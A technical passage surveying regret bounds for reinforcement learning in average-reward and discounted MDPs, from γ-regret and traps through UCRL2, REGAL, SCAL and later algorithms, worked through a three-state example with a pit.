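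Both standards are hard to meet. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable deterministic environments if the discount function is computable. Their proof starts from an environment where "up" always yields 1/2 and "down" yields 0. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making long runs of "down". In a second environment, identical up to that time, every "down" after a long enough run of "down" yields 1. The agent never makes such a run, so it keeps earning 1/2 when a value of at least 3/4 is available.

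Random exploration avoids this obstacle. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) constructed an agent, Inq, that is strongly optimal in every computable environment, including random ones, if it does not become ever more farsighted. The more Inq expects to learn from exploring, the more likely it is to explore. Its probability of exploring tends to zero, but it still learns enough to predict the results of any course of action.

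Yet an agent can meet either standard from inside a trap, because *V*\* depends on the history so far, including the fall. In the 2020 paper, Cohen and colleagues write that "an agent in a trap is (finally) acting optimally". Lattimore and Hutter had made the same point about an agent that deliberately enters a "hell" it cannot escape. They thought the problem was unavoidable for learning in non-ergodic environments in general, and noted that PAC algorithms for arbitrary finite MDPs have it too.

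### The case for measuring from the current state

Theorists have good reasons to accept this. In the earlier example of a porch with two one-way doors, one room gives a reward of 1 per step and the other gives 0. Suppose a second porch has the rooms exchanged. A learner that picks the left door with probability *q* has an expected regret of about (1 − *q*)*T* when the left room is the good one and *qT* when the right room is. At least one of these is *T*/2 or more, so no algorithm can guarantee less than *T*/2 across both environments. Tossing a coin achieves *T*/2.

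Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, use a similar example, in which the first action leads to one of two disconnected sets of states. They explain that Fiechter avoided "unfairly penalizing" learners for a wrong first choice by letting them restart from a fixed state. A measure that starts from the current state avoids the same penalty without restarts. If there is still something to learn in each set, such a measure can also show which algorithm learns it faster, whichever set the agent happens to enter, whereas regret measured from the initial state would mostly reflect the first choice.

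Strehl and Littman also consider two other ways to judge a discounted learner that cannot restart. The first requires near-optimal reward from the initial state, which is unattainable because of the early mistakes that Kearns and Singh described. The second averages the discounted reward over all visited states, but maximising this is equivalent to maximising the ordinary average reward, so the discount factor no longer matters. They therefore average the loss relative to the optimum from each visited state, and show that every PAC-MDP algorithm keeps this average small. This measure counts the reward that the agent actually receives, but still compares it with the optimum from the states the agent has reached.

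When the environment does offer a way back, γ-regret also controls ordinary regret. Zamir and colleagues proved that in every weakly communicating MDP,

$$\text{Regret}(T) \le (1-\gamma)\,\text{sp}(V^{*})\,T + \text{Regret}_{\gamma}(T),$$

where sp(*V*\*) is the difference between the highest and lowest values of *V*\*. We can see why by comparing the two benchmarks. At least one state has a value of (1 − γ)*V*\* no lower than the optimal gain. In any other state, this quantity is lower by at most (1 − γ)sp(*V*\*), so the benchmarks differ by no more than that on each step.

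With *p* = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the span of *V*\* is about 40.6, and the extra term over a million steps is 406,000, which is too large to be useful. With γ = 1 − 1/*T*, the term shrinks to 80.8. If we seal the Pit, the span becomes 0.8/(1 − γ), and the term is 800,000 for every choice of γ, which is as large as the loss we wanted to bound.

Setting γ so close to 1 also turns the rate √(*SAT*/(1 − γ)) into *T*√(*SA*), which exceeds the largest possible regret. Zamir and colleagues therefore proved a γ-regret bound that depends on the span of *V*\* instead of 1/(1 − γ). In a weakly communicating MDP, this span is at most twice the bias span, however close γ is to 1.

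### The objection from irreversible harm

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) object to "defining regret relative to prior errors", citing γ-regret and asymptotic optimality as examples. Under such a definition, an agent that enters Hell on its first step counts as successful, because every later action is as good as any other. They consider this unsuitable for high-stakes uses, since a robotic vehicle cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards.

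They class this approach with assumptions that all errors are recoverable. Strictly speaking, the theorems do not assume this, and they hold even in MDPs full of traps. But the choice of benchmark has much the same effect, because it leaves permanent losses out of the calculation.

Plaut and colleagues do not dispute that an agent with no information cannot solve the two-door problem. They let the agent ask a mentor for help, and compare its total reward with the mentor's when both begin in the same state. This limits the argument from luck, because choosing the wrong door is bad luck only if the agent had no way to find out where it led. If someone could have warned the agent about digging, avoiding the Pit is partly a matter of skill, and a measure that starts afresh from the Pit does not reflect the benefit of asking.

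The issue arises in applied work. *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (2026), a paper on online learning for digital therapies, adopts He and colleagues' form of regret as "the natural choice" for its discounted setting. If early recommendations discourage a patient from following the therapy, later regret is measured from the patient's new, less favourable state.

### Reading the guarantees

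A PAC-MDP bound shows only that the agent rarely passes up a clearly better option that is still available to it. In an experiment, the error count stays flat both for an agent working at Field, which earns a reward of 0.8 per step, and for one stuck in the Pit, which earns 0. A reader therefore needs the reward figures as well as the error count to tell the two cases apart.

A γ-regret bound implies a minimum reward if we have a lower bound on *V*\* in the visited states. If *V*\* is at least *v* in every state, the agent collects at least (1 − γ)*vT* minus its γ-regret. With *p* = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the lowest value is about 39.4, in the Pit, so the minimum reward is about 0.394 per step before we subtract the regret. With the Pit sealed, *v* is 0, and the bound no longer guarantees any positive reward.

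Asymptotic optimality does not guarantee any minimum reward over a finite run. It also does not imply that the agent knows how to act in places it can no longer reach. For example, an agent in the sealed Pit may not know that working at Field is better than waiting at Home.

If an agent falls permanently into a trap, its regret against the gain from the starting state grows in proportion to *T*. A guarantee that this regret grows more slowly than *T* would therefore rule out such a fall, except with the guarantee's probability of failure. The two-door example shows that no algorithm can offer this guarantee in every MDP, so proofs of it need an assumption about the environment, such as a finite diameter.

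## How does UCRL2 turn a finite diameter into a regret bound?

In a communicating MDP, an agent can keep its regret against the gain from the starting state growing more slowly than *T*. Jaksch and colleagues proved this for an algorithm called UCRL2, where UCRL stands for "upper confidence reinforcement learning". With probability at least 1 − δ, from any starting state and for every *T* > 1,

$$\text{Regret}(T) \le 34\, D\, S \sqrt{A\,T \log(T/\delta)} .$$

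The agent needs to know *S*, *A* and δ, but not the diameter *D*. An earlier version, UCRL, had a guarantee only for MDPs that are ergodic in the strict sense. The polynomial bounds for E3 and R-max also imply regret bounds, but these grow at least as fast as *T* to the power 2/3.

### Confidence sets, planning and episodes

UCRL2 follows the principle of optimism in the face of uncertainty, so its agent acts as if the true environment were the most rewarding one consistent with the data. R-max is also optimistic, but its agent assumes the best about a state-action pair only until the pair counts as known, and then uses its estimates. In UCRL2, the optimism about each pair shrinks gradually as data accumulate.

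The agent divides its run into episodes and makes a new plan at the start of each. Suppose an episode starts at time *t*, and the agent has tried action *a* in state *s* a total of *N* times. From these trials it has an average reward *r̂* and observed transition frequencies *p̂*. It treats a mean reward *r̃* and transition probabilities *p̃* as plausible if

$$|\tilde r - \hat r| \le \sqrt{\frac{7\log(2SAt/\delta)}{2N}}, \qquad \sum_{s'} |\tilde p(s') - \hat p(s')| \le \sqrt{\frac{14\,S\log(2At/\delta)}{N}} ,$$

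with *N* replaced by 1 if the agent has never tried the pair. The probability that the true MDP violates any of these limits at time *t* is below δ/(15*t*⁶).

The limits are loose. In the example of Home, Field and Pit, take *S* = 3, *A* = 3, δ = 0.05 and *t* = 1,000,000. The sum of differences between two distributions can't exceed 2, so the limit on it excludes nothing until it falls below 2, which takes about 195 digs. Until then, a model in which digging always leads straight back to Field counts as plausible, even though every dig so far has ended in the Pit.

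The agent next looks for the plausible MDP and the policy that together give the highest gain. Ordinary value iteration, a standard planning method, computes the highest total reward *u*ᵢ(*s*) obtainable in *i* steps from state *s*, for *i* = 1, 2 and so on. **Extended value iteration** also chooses the transition probabilities:

$$u_{i+1}(s) = \max_a \left\{ \tilde r(s,a) + \max_{\tilde p\ \text{plausible}} \sum_{s'} \tilde p(s')\, u_i(s') \right\}, \qquad u_0 = 0,$$

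where *r̃*(*s*, *a*) is now the highest plausible reward. The inner maximum is easy to find. If the limit on the sum of differences is *d*, the agent adds *d*/2 to the probability of the most valuable next state and takes the same amount away from the least valuable ones. With *d* = 0.2, for example, it assumes that digging leads to Field 10% of the time and to the Pit 90% of the time. The iteration stops when the values of all states grow by nearly the same amount per round. This amount is close to the optimistic gain *g̃*, and the resulting policy is within 1/√*t* of the highest plausible gain.

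The agent follows this policy until it has visited some pair as often during the episode as in all earlier episodes together. Each doubling of a pair's visit count takes longer than the last, so there are at most *SA* log₂(8*T*/*SA*) episodes. In the example, the policy changes at most 178 times in a million steps. Committing to a policy keeps the agent from repeatedly turning back halfway between two regions that look equally good.

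### From optimism to the bound

Suppose that the true MDP is among the plausible ones. The optimistic gain *g̃* is then at least *g\**, apart from the planning error of 1/√*t*. We can therefore bound the regret of an episode by how far the agent overestimated the policy it actually followed. In the optimistic model, *g̃* is approximately *r̃* plus the expected value of the next state minus the value of the current one. Subtracting the true mean reward *r* gives the overestimate for one step:

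$$\tilde g - r \;\approx\; (\tilde r - r) \;+\; \sum_{s'} \big(\tilde p(s') - p(s')\big)\, u(s') \;+\; \Big(\sum_{s'} p(s')\,u(s') - u(s)\Big).$$

The three terms are the error in the reward, the effect of the error in the transition probabilities, and the expected change in *u* on a real step. Over an episode, these changes add up to the difference between the last and first values of *u*, plus random noise. The reward errors shrink as the agent gathers data and do not depend on *D*. The transition errors shrink too, but each is multiplied by *u*, so the proof needs a limit on how much *u* can vary between states.

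The diameter provides this limit for the same reason that it limits the bias span. An agent in the worst state can reach the best one in at most *D* steps on average, losing at most 1 in reward per step. The true transitions are among the plausible ones, so this route also exists in the optimistic model, and the span of *u* is at most *D*. *Logarithmic Regret of Exploration in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2025) calls this property crucial to the analysis of algorithms based on extended value iteration.

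It remains to add up the transition errors:

1. The true and the optimistic probabilities both lie within the limit around *p̂*, so they differ by at most twice the limit. Only differences in *u* matter, so we can shift its values to lie between −*D*/2 and *D*/2. One visit to a pair then costs at most *D* √(14*S* log(2*AT*/δ)/*N*).
2. Over all visits to a pair, the sum of 1/√*N* is at most (1 + √2) times the square root of the final count. The doubling rule ensures this, because *N* is never badly out of date within an episode.
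3. There are *SA* pairs and *T* visits. The sum of the square roots is largest when every pair receives an equal share, and it then equals √(*SAT*).

Multiplying *D*√*S* by √(*SAT*) gives *DS*√(*AT*). One √*S* comes from estimating probabilities for *S* possible next states, and the other from having *S* states to learn about. The remaining terms are the noise, regret of at most *D* per episode, and regret of at most √*T* from episodes in which the true MDP was not plausible. These terms grow no faster, and Jaksch and colleagues absorb them into the constant 34.

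When *D* is infinite, the limit on *u* fails. Suppose the agent has tried many times to climb out of the sealed Pit but still considers a small escape probability *q* plausible. In its optimistic model, an escape takes 1/*q* steps on average, so being outside is worth about *g̃*/*q* more than being in the Pit. The transition error is *q*, and *q* times this difference is about *g̃*, so more data reduce *q* without reducing the product. The overestimate therefore stays at least about 0.8 per step, and its sum grows in proportion to *T*.

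### How loose is the bound?

With rewards between 0 and 1, regret cannot exceed *T*, so the bound is informative only once it is below *T*. In the example with *p* = 0.01, where *D* = 101, the bound falls below *T* after about 8.2 billion steps. With *p* = 0.001, where *D* = 1,001, it does so after just under a trillion steps.

The algorithm itself probably loses much less. At Field, the agent will not start an episode by planning to dig if working looks better. Working looks at least as good as its true reward of 0.8. Digging has never paid anything, so the agent's optimistic estimate of its reward falls below 0.8 once

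$$N > \frac{3.5\,\log(360\,t)}{0.8^{2}} ,$$

which is 157 digs at 8.2 billion steps. The last episode that includes digging could double the count to about 314. At 81.6 units of reward per dig, the agent would lose about 26,000 in total, while the theorem at this point permits a loss of 8.2 billion. This rough calculation leaves out some extra digs early in the run, when the agent knows little about any state. With *p* = 0.001, it gives a loss of about 290,000 by the time the bound becomes informative. The estimated loss thus grows roughly in proportion to *D*, whereas the time until the bound becomes informative grows with *D*².

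Part of the looseness comes from simplifying the formula. The transition errors contribute only about 13 to the constant 34. Jaksch and colleagues bound the much smaller reward errors by the same expression, which adds another 13.

The limit on *u* can also be looser than necessary. *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process* (2019) points out that it leaves out rewards collected on the way to the best state, and replaces *D* with a quantity that includes them. This does not help in the example, where climbing earns no reward. *Problem Dependent Reinforcement Learning Bounds Which Can Identify Bandit Structure in MDPs* (2019) considers problems in which actions affect the reward but not the next state. In these problems, UCRL2 soon performs roughly as if *D* were 1, whatever the true diameter.

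### What no algorithm can avoid

Some dependence on the diameter is unavoidable. Jaksch and colleagues proved that for any algorithm and any *S* ≥ 10, *A* ≥ 10, *D* ≥ 20 (log *S*)/(log *A*) and *T* ≥ *DSA*, there is an MDP on which the expected regret is at least of order √(*DSAT*).

The construction starts from a gadget with two states, one with reward 0 and the other with reward 1. In the reward-1 state, every action leads to the other state with probability *q* = 4/*D*. In the reward-0 state, every action also leads to the other state with probability *q*, except that one action may have a slightly higher probability, *q* + ε. Without that better action, the agent spends half its time in each state. If it exists, always choosing it raises the gain from 1/2 by about ε/(4*q*).

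The full MDP contains about *S*/2 copies of this gadget, and only one copy has a good action. Extra actions with zero reward connect the zero states in a tree, so the agent can travel between any two copies in few steps and the diameter stays within *D*. About half the actions are candidates for the good one and the rest are for travel, so there are *n* ≈ *SA*/4 candidates in all.

The rest of the proof compares an MDP that has a good action with one that has none. Each trial of the good action provides at most ε²/*q* nats (the natural-logarithm version of bits) of information about which MDP the agent is in. The agent spends about *T*/2 steps in zero states, so each of the *n* candidate actions gets about *T*/(2*n*) trials on average. If ε is a small multiple of √(*nq*/*T*), that is too few to identify the good action reliably. Jaksch and colleagues set ε to 1/5 of √(*nq*/*T*). The resulting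 loss is about *T* × ε/(4*q*), or √(*nT*/*q*)/20, which is of order √(*DSAT*).

For instance, let *S* = *A* = 10, *D* = 100 and *T* = 1,000,000. There are 20 candidates, of which 19 lead to the rewarding state with probability 0.04 and one with probability 0.04018. An agent that never finds the better one loses about 1,100 units of reward. No mistake in this MDP has lasting consequences, but the diameter still matters because the agent changes state only about once every *D*/4 steps, so it rarely observes the transitions it needs to count.

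The theorem gives the lower bound as 0.015 √(*DSAT*). The proof establishes the factor 0.015 for a quantity between a fifth and a quarter of √(*DSAT*), so it supports a constant of about 0.003, with the same order of growth. Setting *D* = *T*/(*SA*) then gives a regret of at least 0.003*T*. So for any algorithm and any run length above a modest minimum, there is a communicating MDP in which the algorithm loses a fixed fraction of the available reward. A finite diameter is useful in practice only if the run is much longer than *DSA*.

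To separate the sources of the eight billion steps, the table shows when each of three expressions falls below *T* in the example. Only the first is a proved bound. The second drops the constant, and the third also uses the lower bound's dependence on *D* and *S*.

| Expression | *D* = 101 | *D* = 1,001 |
|---|---|---|
| 34 *DS* √(*AT* log(*T*/δ)) | 8.2 billion steps | 960 billion steps |
| *DS* √(*AT* log(*T*/δ)) | 5.1 million | 630 million |
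| √(*DSAT* log(*T*/δ)) | 11,200 | 133,000 |

### UCRL2B and UCRL3

UCRL2's upper bound exceeds the lower bound by a factor of √(*DS*), apart from constants and logarithms. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2020), in *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality*, removed √*D* from this gap. Their variant, UCRL2B, uses a separate confidence interval for each transition probability, which is narrower when the observed outcomes vary little. If an agent has dug 1,000 times by step 1,000,000 and every dig has led to the Pit, UCRL2 still allows up to a 44% chance that the next dig leads elsewhere, while UCRL2B allows up to about 8%.

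The proof also uses the variance of *u* at the next state instead of its full span. An agent that climbs out of the Pit gains about 80 in bias, but each attempt succeeds with a probability of only 0.01. The variance per attempt is therefore about 63, compared with a *D*² of about 10,000. In general, large changes in value cannot happen on every step, so the total variance over *T* steps is of order *DT* instead of *D*²*T*. Taking the square root gives √*D* in place of *D*, and the regret of UCRL2B is at most of order

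$$\sqrt{D\,\Gamma S A T} \;+\; D^{2}S^{2}A ,$$

up to logarithmic factors, where Γ is the largest number of possible next states for any pair.

The second term does not grow with *T*, apart from logarithmic factors, but it dominates the bound until *T* is very large. In the example, the bound would stay above *T* for more than 100 million steps even if the theorem's unspecified constant were 1. The period before a bound reaches its best rate is called the burn-in. A long burn-in is partly unavoidable. Zamir and colleagues proved that, without prior information about the bias span, no algorithm can guarantee an additive term that grows more slowly than the square of the span.

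Bourel, Maillard and Talebi (2020), in *Tightening Exploration in Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning*, describe UCRL2 and its variants as mostly theoretical, because in experiments they have a long burn-in before they start to learn, even in simple environments. They wanted to know whether optimism itself or only loose confidence bounds caused this delay. Their algorithm, UCRL3, uses tighter bounds that hold simultaneously at all times, and its planning ignores very unlikely next states when doing so hardly changes the optimistic value. In their experiments, its burn-in was about ten times shorter than UCRL2's. They conclude that optimistic algorithms can be much stronger than UCRL2 suggests, though not necessarily the best choice.

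The UCRL3 bound also contains a **local diameter** for each state *s*, which is the longest of the fastest journeys between states that the agent can reach from *s* in one step. The bound multiplies the square of the local diameter by a measure of how random the transition is, which is zero for a deterministic transition. In the example, only climbing has a random outcome, so this product is zero for every other action. Without constants and the shared factor √(*T* log(*T*/δ)), the leading coefficient is 525 for UCRL2 and about 121 for UCRL3. Of the 121, 101 comes from a separate term equal to the ordinary diameter.

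Other algorithms have closed the rest of the gap. *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2019) states a bound of order √(*DSAT*) for UCRL-V, although the comparison tables by Bourel and colleagues and Zamir and colleagues do not list it. *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (2024) reaches the optimal order with the bias span in place of *D*. This line of work began with Bartlett and Tewari's REGAL.

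### Logarithmic regret

The √*T* lower bound relies on choosing a new MDP for each *T*, with the good action's advantage shrinking as *T* grows. If the MDP stays fixed while *T* grows, the agent eventually has enough data to tell good policies from bad ones, and its regret can grow much more slowly.

Let *g*ap be the difference between the optimal gain and the next highest gain that any policy achieves from any state. In the example it is 0.3, the difference between working at Field and waiting at Home. Jaksch and colleagues proved that the expected regret of UCRL2 is at most of order

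$$\frac{D^{2}S^{2}A\,\log T}{g_{\text{ap}}}$$

plus a constant that depends on how quickly policies approach their gains. They first show that the agent spends at most 34²*D*²*S*²*A* log(*T*/δ)/ε² steps in episodes with an average regret above ε. They then set ε to half the gap. A long episode with a smaller average regret must have used an optimal policy, since any other policy would have lost more. In the example, the bound is still more than a billion times log *T*.

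The best possible multiple of log *T* is far smaller. In *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes*, Boone and Maillard (2025) study **consistent** learners, whose regret grows more slowly than any positive power of *T* in every MDP of a given class. This excludes a learner that does well in one MDP only because it always plays that MDP's best policy. They proved that every consistent learner has an expected regret of at least *K*(*M*) log *T* in a communicating MDP *M*, where *K*(*M*) is a constant for that MDP, up to terms that grow more slowly than log *T*. Theorists had known such a constant for ergodic MDPs since the 1980s, but not for communicating MDPs in general.

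The constant is the lowest cost of ruling out every **confusing model**. A confusing model is an MDP that behaves exactly like *M* wherever an optimal policy for *M* keeps going, but has entirely different optimal policies. An agent that only exploits what it knows can never detect the difference, so it has to keep testing actions that look bad. Formally,

$$K(M) = \inf_{\mu} \left\{ \sum_{s,a} \mu(s,a)\,\Delta(s,a) \;:\; \sum_{s,a} \mu(s,a)\, \text{KL}_{s,a}(M \,\|\, M') \ge 1 \ \text{ for every confusing } M' \right\}.$$

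Here μ(*s*, *a*) is the number of visits to the pair (*s*, *a*) divided by log *T*, and Δ is the Bellman gap. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much information one visit gives against *M′*. The visit counts must also be achievable, so the agent must enter each state as often as it leaves.

Suppose every reward in the example is 0 or 1, with the same means as before. In one confusing model, waiting at Home has a mean reward slightly above 0.8. Each wait gives about 0.22 units of information against this model, so the agent has to wait about 4.5 log *T* times, which adds 1.3 log *T* to its regret. In another confusing model, digging has a mean reward of 0.9 and leads back to Field with probability 0.999. A dig that gives no reward and ends in the Pit would then have a probability of only 1 in 10,000, so each dig gives 9.2 units of information. The agent needs only about 0.11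 log *T* digs, but each adds 81.6 to its regret, for a total of 8.9 log *T*. *K*(*M*) is therefore at least 10. With *p* = 0.001, a similar calculation gives at least 70, so the regret from necessary exploration grows almost in proportion to the diameter.

Boone constructed an algorithm whose expected regret matches *K*(*M*) log *T* in every communicating MDP, again up to terms that grow more slowly than log *T*. UCRL2 does not achieve this. Suppose that two states each have an action that stays in that state and gives the same optimal reward, while switching between them gives no reward. In the class of MDPs that Boone considers for this case, *K*(*M*) is zero. But the doubling rule makes UCRL2 switch a number of times proportional to log *T*, and it loses reward with each switch. Boone's algorithm switches less often, but still often enough to keep its estimates for both states up to date.

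Boone's agent must estimate *K*(*M*) from data, which is difficult because a slight change in the MDP can make the constant jump. In one example, some actions are tied for optimal and *K*(*M*) is about 1.1. If a small difference θ breaks the tie, *K* becomes about 1/(2θ), or 500 for θ = 0.001. No finite amount of data can establish that two actions are exactly tied, so an estimate of *K* based directly on the observed frequencies may be badly wrong. Boone's agent therefore treats every action that may be optimal as optimal. It can then use these actions to move around with little regret, and it drops any that later prove to be worse.

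Boone and Maillard proved that computing *K*(*M*) is intractable in general, even when *M* is fully known. The matching result is also purely asymptotic, so it does not establish how long a run must be before *K*(*M*) log *T* describes the regret well.

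## Can a regret bound depend on something smaller than the diameter?

UCRL2's regret bound grows with the diameter, which measures the longest journey in steps. But regret is lost reward, and the agent loses little on a long journey if it earns almost the optimal gain on the way. The bias span measures this loss directly, as the total reward an agent gives up by starting in the worst state instead of the best. Fruit, Pirotta and colleagues (2018) draw this distinction in *Efficient Bias-Span-Constrained Exploration-Exploitation in Reinforcement Learning* and point out that the diameter can be arbitrarily larger than the span.

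Below, *H* is the bias span of the true environment, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Regret rates omit constants and logarithmic factors.

### From travel time to lost reward

Bartlett and Tewari placed a third quantity between the span and the diameter. The **one-way diameter** considers only journeys to the state with the highest bias, *s̄*:

$$D_{\text{ow}} = \max_{s} \min_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\left[\,T(\bar s \mid \pi, s)\,\right].$$

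It cannot exceed *D*, which covers journeys to every state. That *H* cannot exceed *D*ow follows from the travel argument behind Bartlett and Tewari's bound on bias differences. To make it exact, let *V*ⁿ(*s*) be the highest expected total reward obtainable in *n* steps from state *s*. As *n* grows, the difference in *V*ⁿ between two states approaches the difference between their biases. An agent in *s* can always travel to *s̄*, which takes a random number of steps τ, and play optimally for the remaining *n* − τ steps. This plan earns at least the expected value of *V*ⁿ⁻ᵗᵃᵘ(*s̄*), where "tau" is τ, so

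$$h(\bar s) - h(s) = \lim_{n\to\infty} \left[ V^{n}(\bar s) - V^{n}(s) \right] \le \lim_{n\to\infty} \mathbb{E}\left[ V^{n}(\bar s) - V^{n-\tau}(\bar s) \right] = g^{*}\,\mathbb{E}[\tau].$$

The last equality holds because each extra step in a long run adds the optimal gain *g\** to the total. Since *g\** is at most 1, *H* ≤ *D*ow ≤ *D*.

The limit may not exist if the agent's movement through the states is periodic. Bartlett and Tewari handle this case by giving every action the same extra probability of staying in place and scaling down the rewards to match. The biases stay the same, while the gain falls and travel times rise by the same factor, so the inequality also holds for the original process.

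The span *H* can be much smaller than the one-way diameter, which can be much smaller than the diameter. In Bartlett and Tewari's example, state 1 gives a reward of 1 − α per step and state 2 gives 1. An agent in state 1 can stay or try to leave, which succeeds with probability ε, and no action leads back from state 2. The optimal gain is 1. Each step in state 1 gives α less than that, and leaving takes 1/ε steps on average, so *H* = α/ε. With α = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the span is 10, the one-way diameter is 100 and the diameter is infinite. This MDP is not weakly communicating, because a policy can stay in state 1 forever. Removing the stay action makes it weakly communicating without changing any of the three quantities.

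### REGAL and an error in its proof

Bartlett and Tewari's algorithm, REGAL, works like UCRL2 but chooses a different model at the start of each episode. Instead of the plausible MDP with the highest gain, it looks for the one that maximises

$$g^{*}(M) - C_k\, \text{sp}(h_M),$$

where sp(*h*M) is the bias span of model *M* and *C*k sets the weight of the penalty in episode *k*. Suppose a model contains a very rewarding state that the agent can reach only through an extremely unlikely transition. Its gain is high, but so is its span, and the penalty makes it unattractive. The resulting regret is of order *HS*√(*AT*), which is UCRL2's rate with *H* in place of *D*.

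REGAL cannot run as stated because the right penalty weight depends on how often the agent will visit each state-action pair during the coming episode. Bartlett and Tewari proposed two variants. REGAL.C takes an upper bound *c* on the span and considers only models whose span is at most *c*. They gave no efficient way to find the best such model, and Fruit, Pirotta and colleagues suspect that a best one may not exist. REGAL.D was meant to need no prior information. It guesses the length of an episode, sets the penalty accordingly, and doubles the guess whenever it is too low.

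In their paper on non-communicating MDPs, Fruit and colleagues reported an error in the proof for REGAL.D. Let ℓ be the guessed length, *n* ≤ ℓ the number of steps the agent actually takes, and *K* a positive constant. The proof needs the following expression to be at most zero:

$$K\sqrt{n} - \frac{K}{\sqrt{\ell}}\, n .$$

It replaces *n* with ℓ in both terms, which gives exactly zero. This is valid in the first term, where a larger *n* can only raise the expression. But the second term is subtracted, so a larger *n* there lowers the expression, and the substitution doesn't give an upper bound. If the agent stops after a quarter of the guessed length, the true value is *K*√ℓ/4 rather than zero.

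Fruit and colleagues tried to repair the proof. A heavier penalty cancels the positive remainder but makes another part of the bound too large, and they found no way to solve the problem by changing when episodes end. They conjectured that penalising the span might not be enough to learn in MDPs with infinite diameter. The error does not affect the theorems for REGAL and REGAL.C.

### SCAL caps the values

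Fruit, Pirotta and colleagues turned REGAL.C into an algorithm that a computer can run efficiently, called SCAL. It limits the values during planning instead of searching for models with a small span. Let *ũ*(*s*) be the value of state *s* after one ordinary round of extended value iteration. SCAL replaces it with

$$\min\left\{\, \tilde u(s),\; \min_{s'} \tilde u(s') + c \,\right\},$$

so no state can appear more than *c* better than the worst one. If *c* is at least *H*, the regret is of order max(1, *c*)√(Γ*SAT*), where Γ is again the largest number of possible next states.

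The cap limits how long the agent keeps trying to reach a state that it is unlikely to reach. Suppose the agent has never seen a certain state but still considers a probability *q* of reaching it plausible. Without a cap, the optimistic value of that state can be of order 1/*q*, so trying to reach it stays attractive however small *q* becomes. With a cap of *c*, each attempt gains at most *qc*, and the agent stops trying once this is less than the reward it gives up by trying.

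Fruit, Pirotta and colleagues tested algorithms on a problem with three states and a single decision, where the wrong action led to a bad state with probability 0.005. The diameter was about 200 and the span about 1. When they varied the probability of reaching the bad state, the regret of a UCRL2-type algorithm after 25 million steps grew in proportion to the diameter. SCAL had lower regret, which fell further with smaller values of *c*. When they set the probability to zero, the diameter became infinite and the UCRL2-type algorithm's regret grew linearly with time, while SCAL quickly found the optimal policy.

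These results require *c* to be at least *H*. If *c* is smaller, SCAL has no regret guarantee and may settle on a policy arbitrarily worse than the optimum.

### Is regret proportional to the span unavoidable?

Bartlett and Tewari stated that, for any algorithm, some MDP with a one-way diameter of at most *d* causes regret of at least order *d*√(*SAT*), but they only sketched the proof. In *On Lower Bounds for Regret in Reinforcement Learning*, Osband and Van Roy (2016) tried to complete the proof with standard techniques and obtained only a lower bound of order √(*dSAT*). They concluded that the claim was a conjecture and probably false.

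They suspected that the sketch counts some losses more than once. With *p* = 0.01, a dig reduces future reward by 81.6, which already includes the reward missed during the hundred or so steps of climbing that follow. We can count the whole loss at the dig or spread it over the climb, but counting a loss of this size at every step would include the same missed reward many times.

Osband and Van Roy conjectured that some algorithm achieves √(*DSAT*), matching the lower bound of Jaksch and colleagues. That bound alone would not refute Bartlett and Tewari's claim, because the MDP in their sketch has a diameter of *d*², so √(*DSAT*) equals *d*√(*SAT*). Later algorithms have achieved an upper bound of √(*HSAT*), which does refute the claim for large *d* and long enough runs, since *H* is at most *d*. This rate is also the best possible in general, because the span and the diameter differ only by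 a constant factor in the hard MDPs of Jaksch and colleagues.

### Estimating the biases

*Regret Minimization for Reinforcement Learning by Evaluating the Optimal Bias Function* (Zhang and Ji, 2019) was the first paper to achieve √(*HSAT*), with an algorithm called EBF. UCRL2 has an extra factor of √*S* because it guards against errors in the transition probabilities for every possible assignment of values to states. If the agent knew the true biases, it would need to estimate only the expected bias of the next state for each state-action pair, which would remove the extra factor.

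EBF therefore estimates differences in bias from the agent's trips between states. If the agent plays optimally on the way from *s* to *s′*, its expected shortfall from the optimal gain during the trip equals *h*(*s′*) − *h*(*s*). For a trip from the Pit to Field, this difference is 80.8.

Wrong actions distort the estimate. A trip from Field to the Pit takes one dig, with a shortfall of 0.8, so the estimate is that the bias rises by 0.8. It actually falls by 80.8, and the difference of 81.6 is exactly the regret of digging. An estimate is therefore accurate if the agent has often travelled between the two states with little regret. Better estimates also help the agent keep its regret low.

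EBF needs an upper bound on the span as input. It also has to choose a policy, transition probabilities, biases and a gain together, and there is no known efficient way to do this. *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs*, by Boone and Zhang, removes both obstacles with an algorithm called PMEVI-DT. In place of prior knowledge, it assumes that the span is at most *T*^(1/5), which is true once *T* ≥ *H*⁵. It then adds two operations to each round of extended value iteration:

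- **Mitigation** limits how far the optimistic value of the next state can exceed the value calculated from the observed frequencies.
- **Projection** lowers the values of states until their differences agree with the estimated bias differences.

The regret of PMEVI-DT is of order

$$\sqrt{HSAT} + H S^{5/2} A^{3/2}\, T^{9/20}.$$

The exponent 9/20 is only slightly below 1/2, so the second term takes a very long time to become negligible. The two terms are equal when *T* = *H*¹⁰*S*⁴⁰*A*²⁰, which is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ steps in the example with *p* = 0.01.

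Boone and Zhang also tested their planning method on river-swim, a small benchmark with a large diameter and span. Without prior information, algorithms that used the method performed almost the same as the original versions. Most of the regret arose early in the run, before the agent could estimate the biases. When they gave PMEVI-DT correct information about the biases in a three-state version, its burn-in became much shorter.

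### A shorter burn-in

Zamir and colleagues achieved the same leading rate in March 2026 without estimating biases. Their algorithm, FOCUS, plans with discounted values, using a discount factor of 1 − 1/*T*. It caps these values as SCAL does and adds an uncertainty bonus that is smaller when the observed outcomes vary little. At the start of each episode, it repeats the planning calculation until the values converge. Earlier algorithms of this type did only one round of planning per step, so their very high initial estimates fell slowly even when the data already justified lower ones. The inequality between γ-regret and ordinary regret then converts the discounted guarantee into an average-reward guarantee.

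If the cap *c* is at least 2*H*, the regret of FOCUS is of order

$$\sqrt{SA\cdot \text{Var}} + \Gamma c S A .$$

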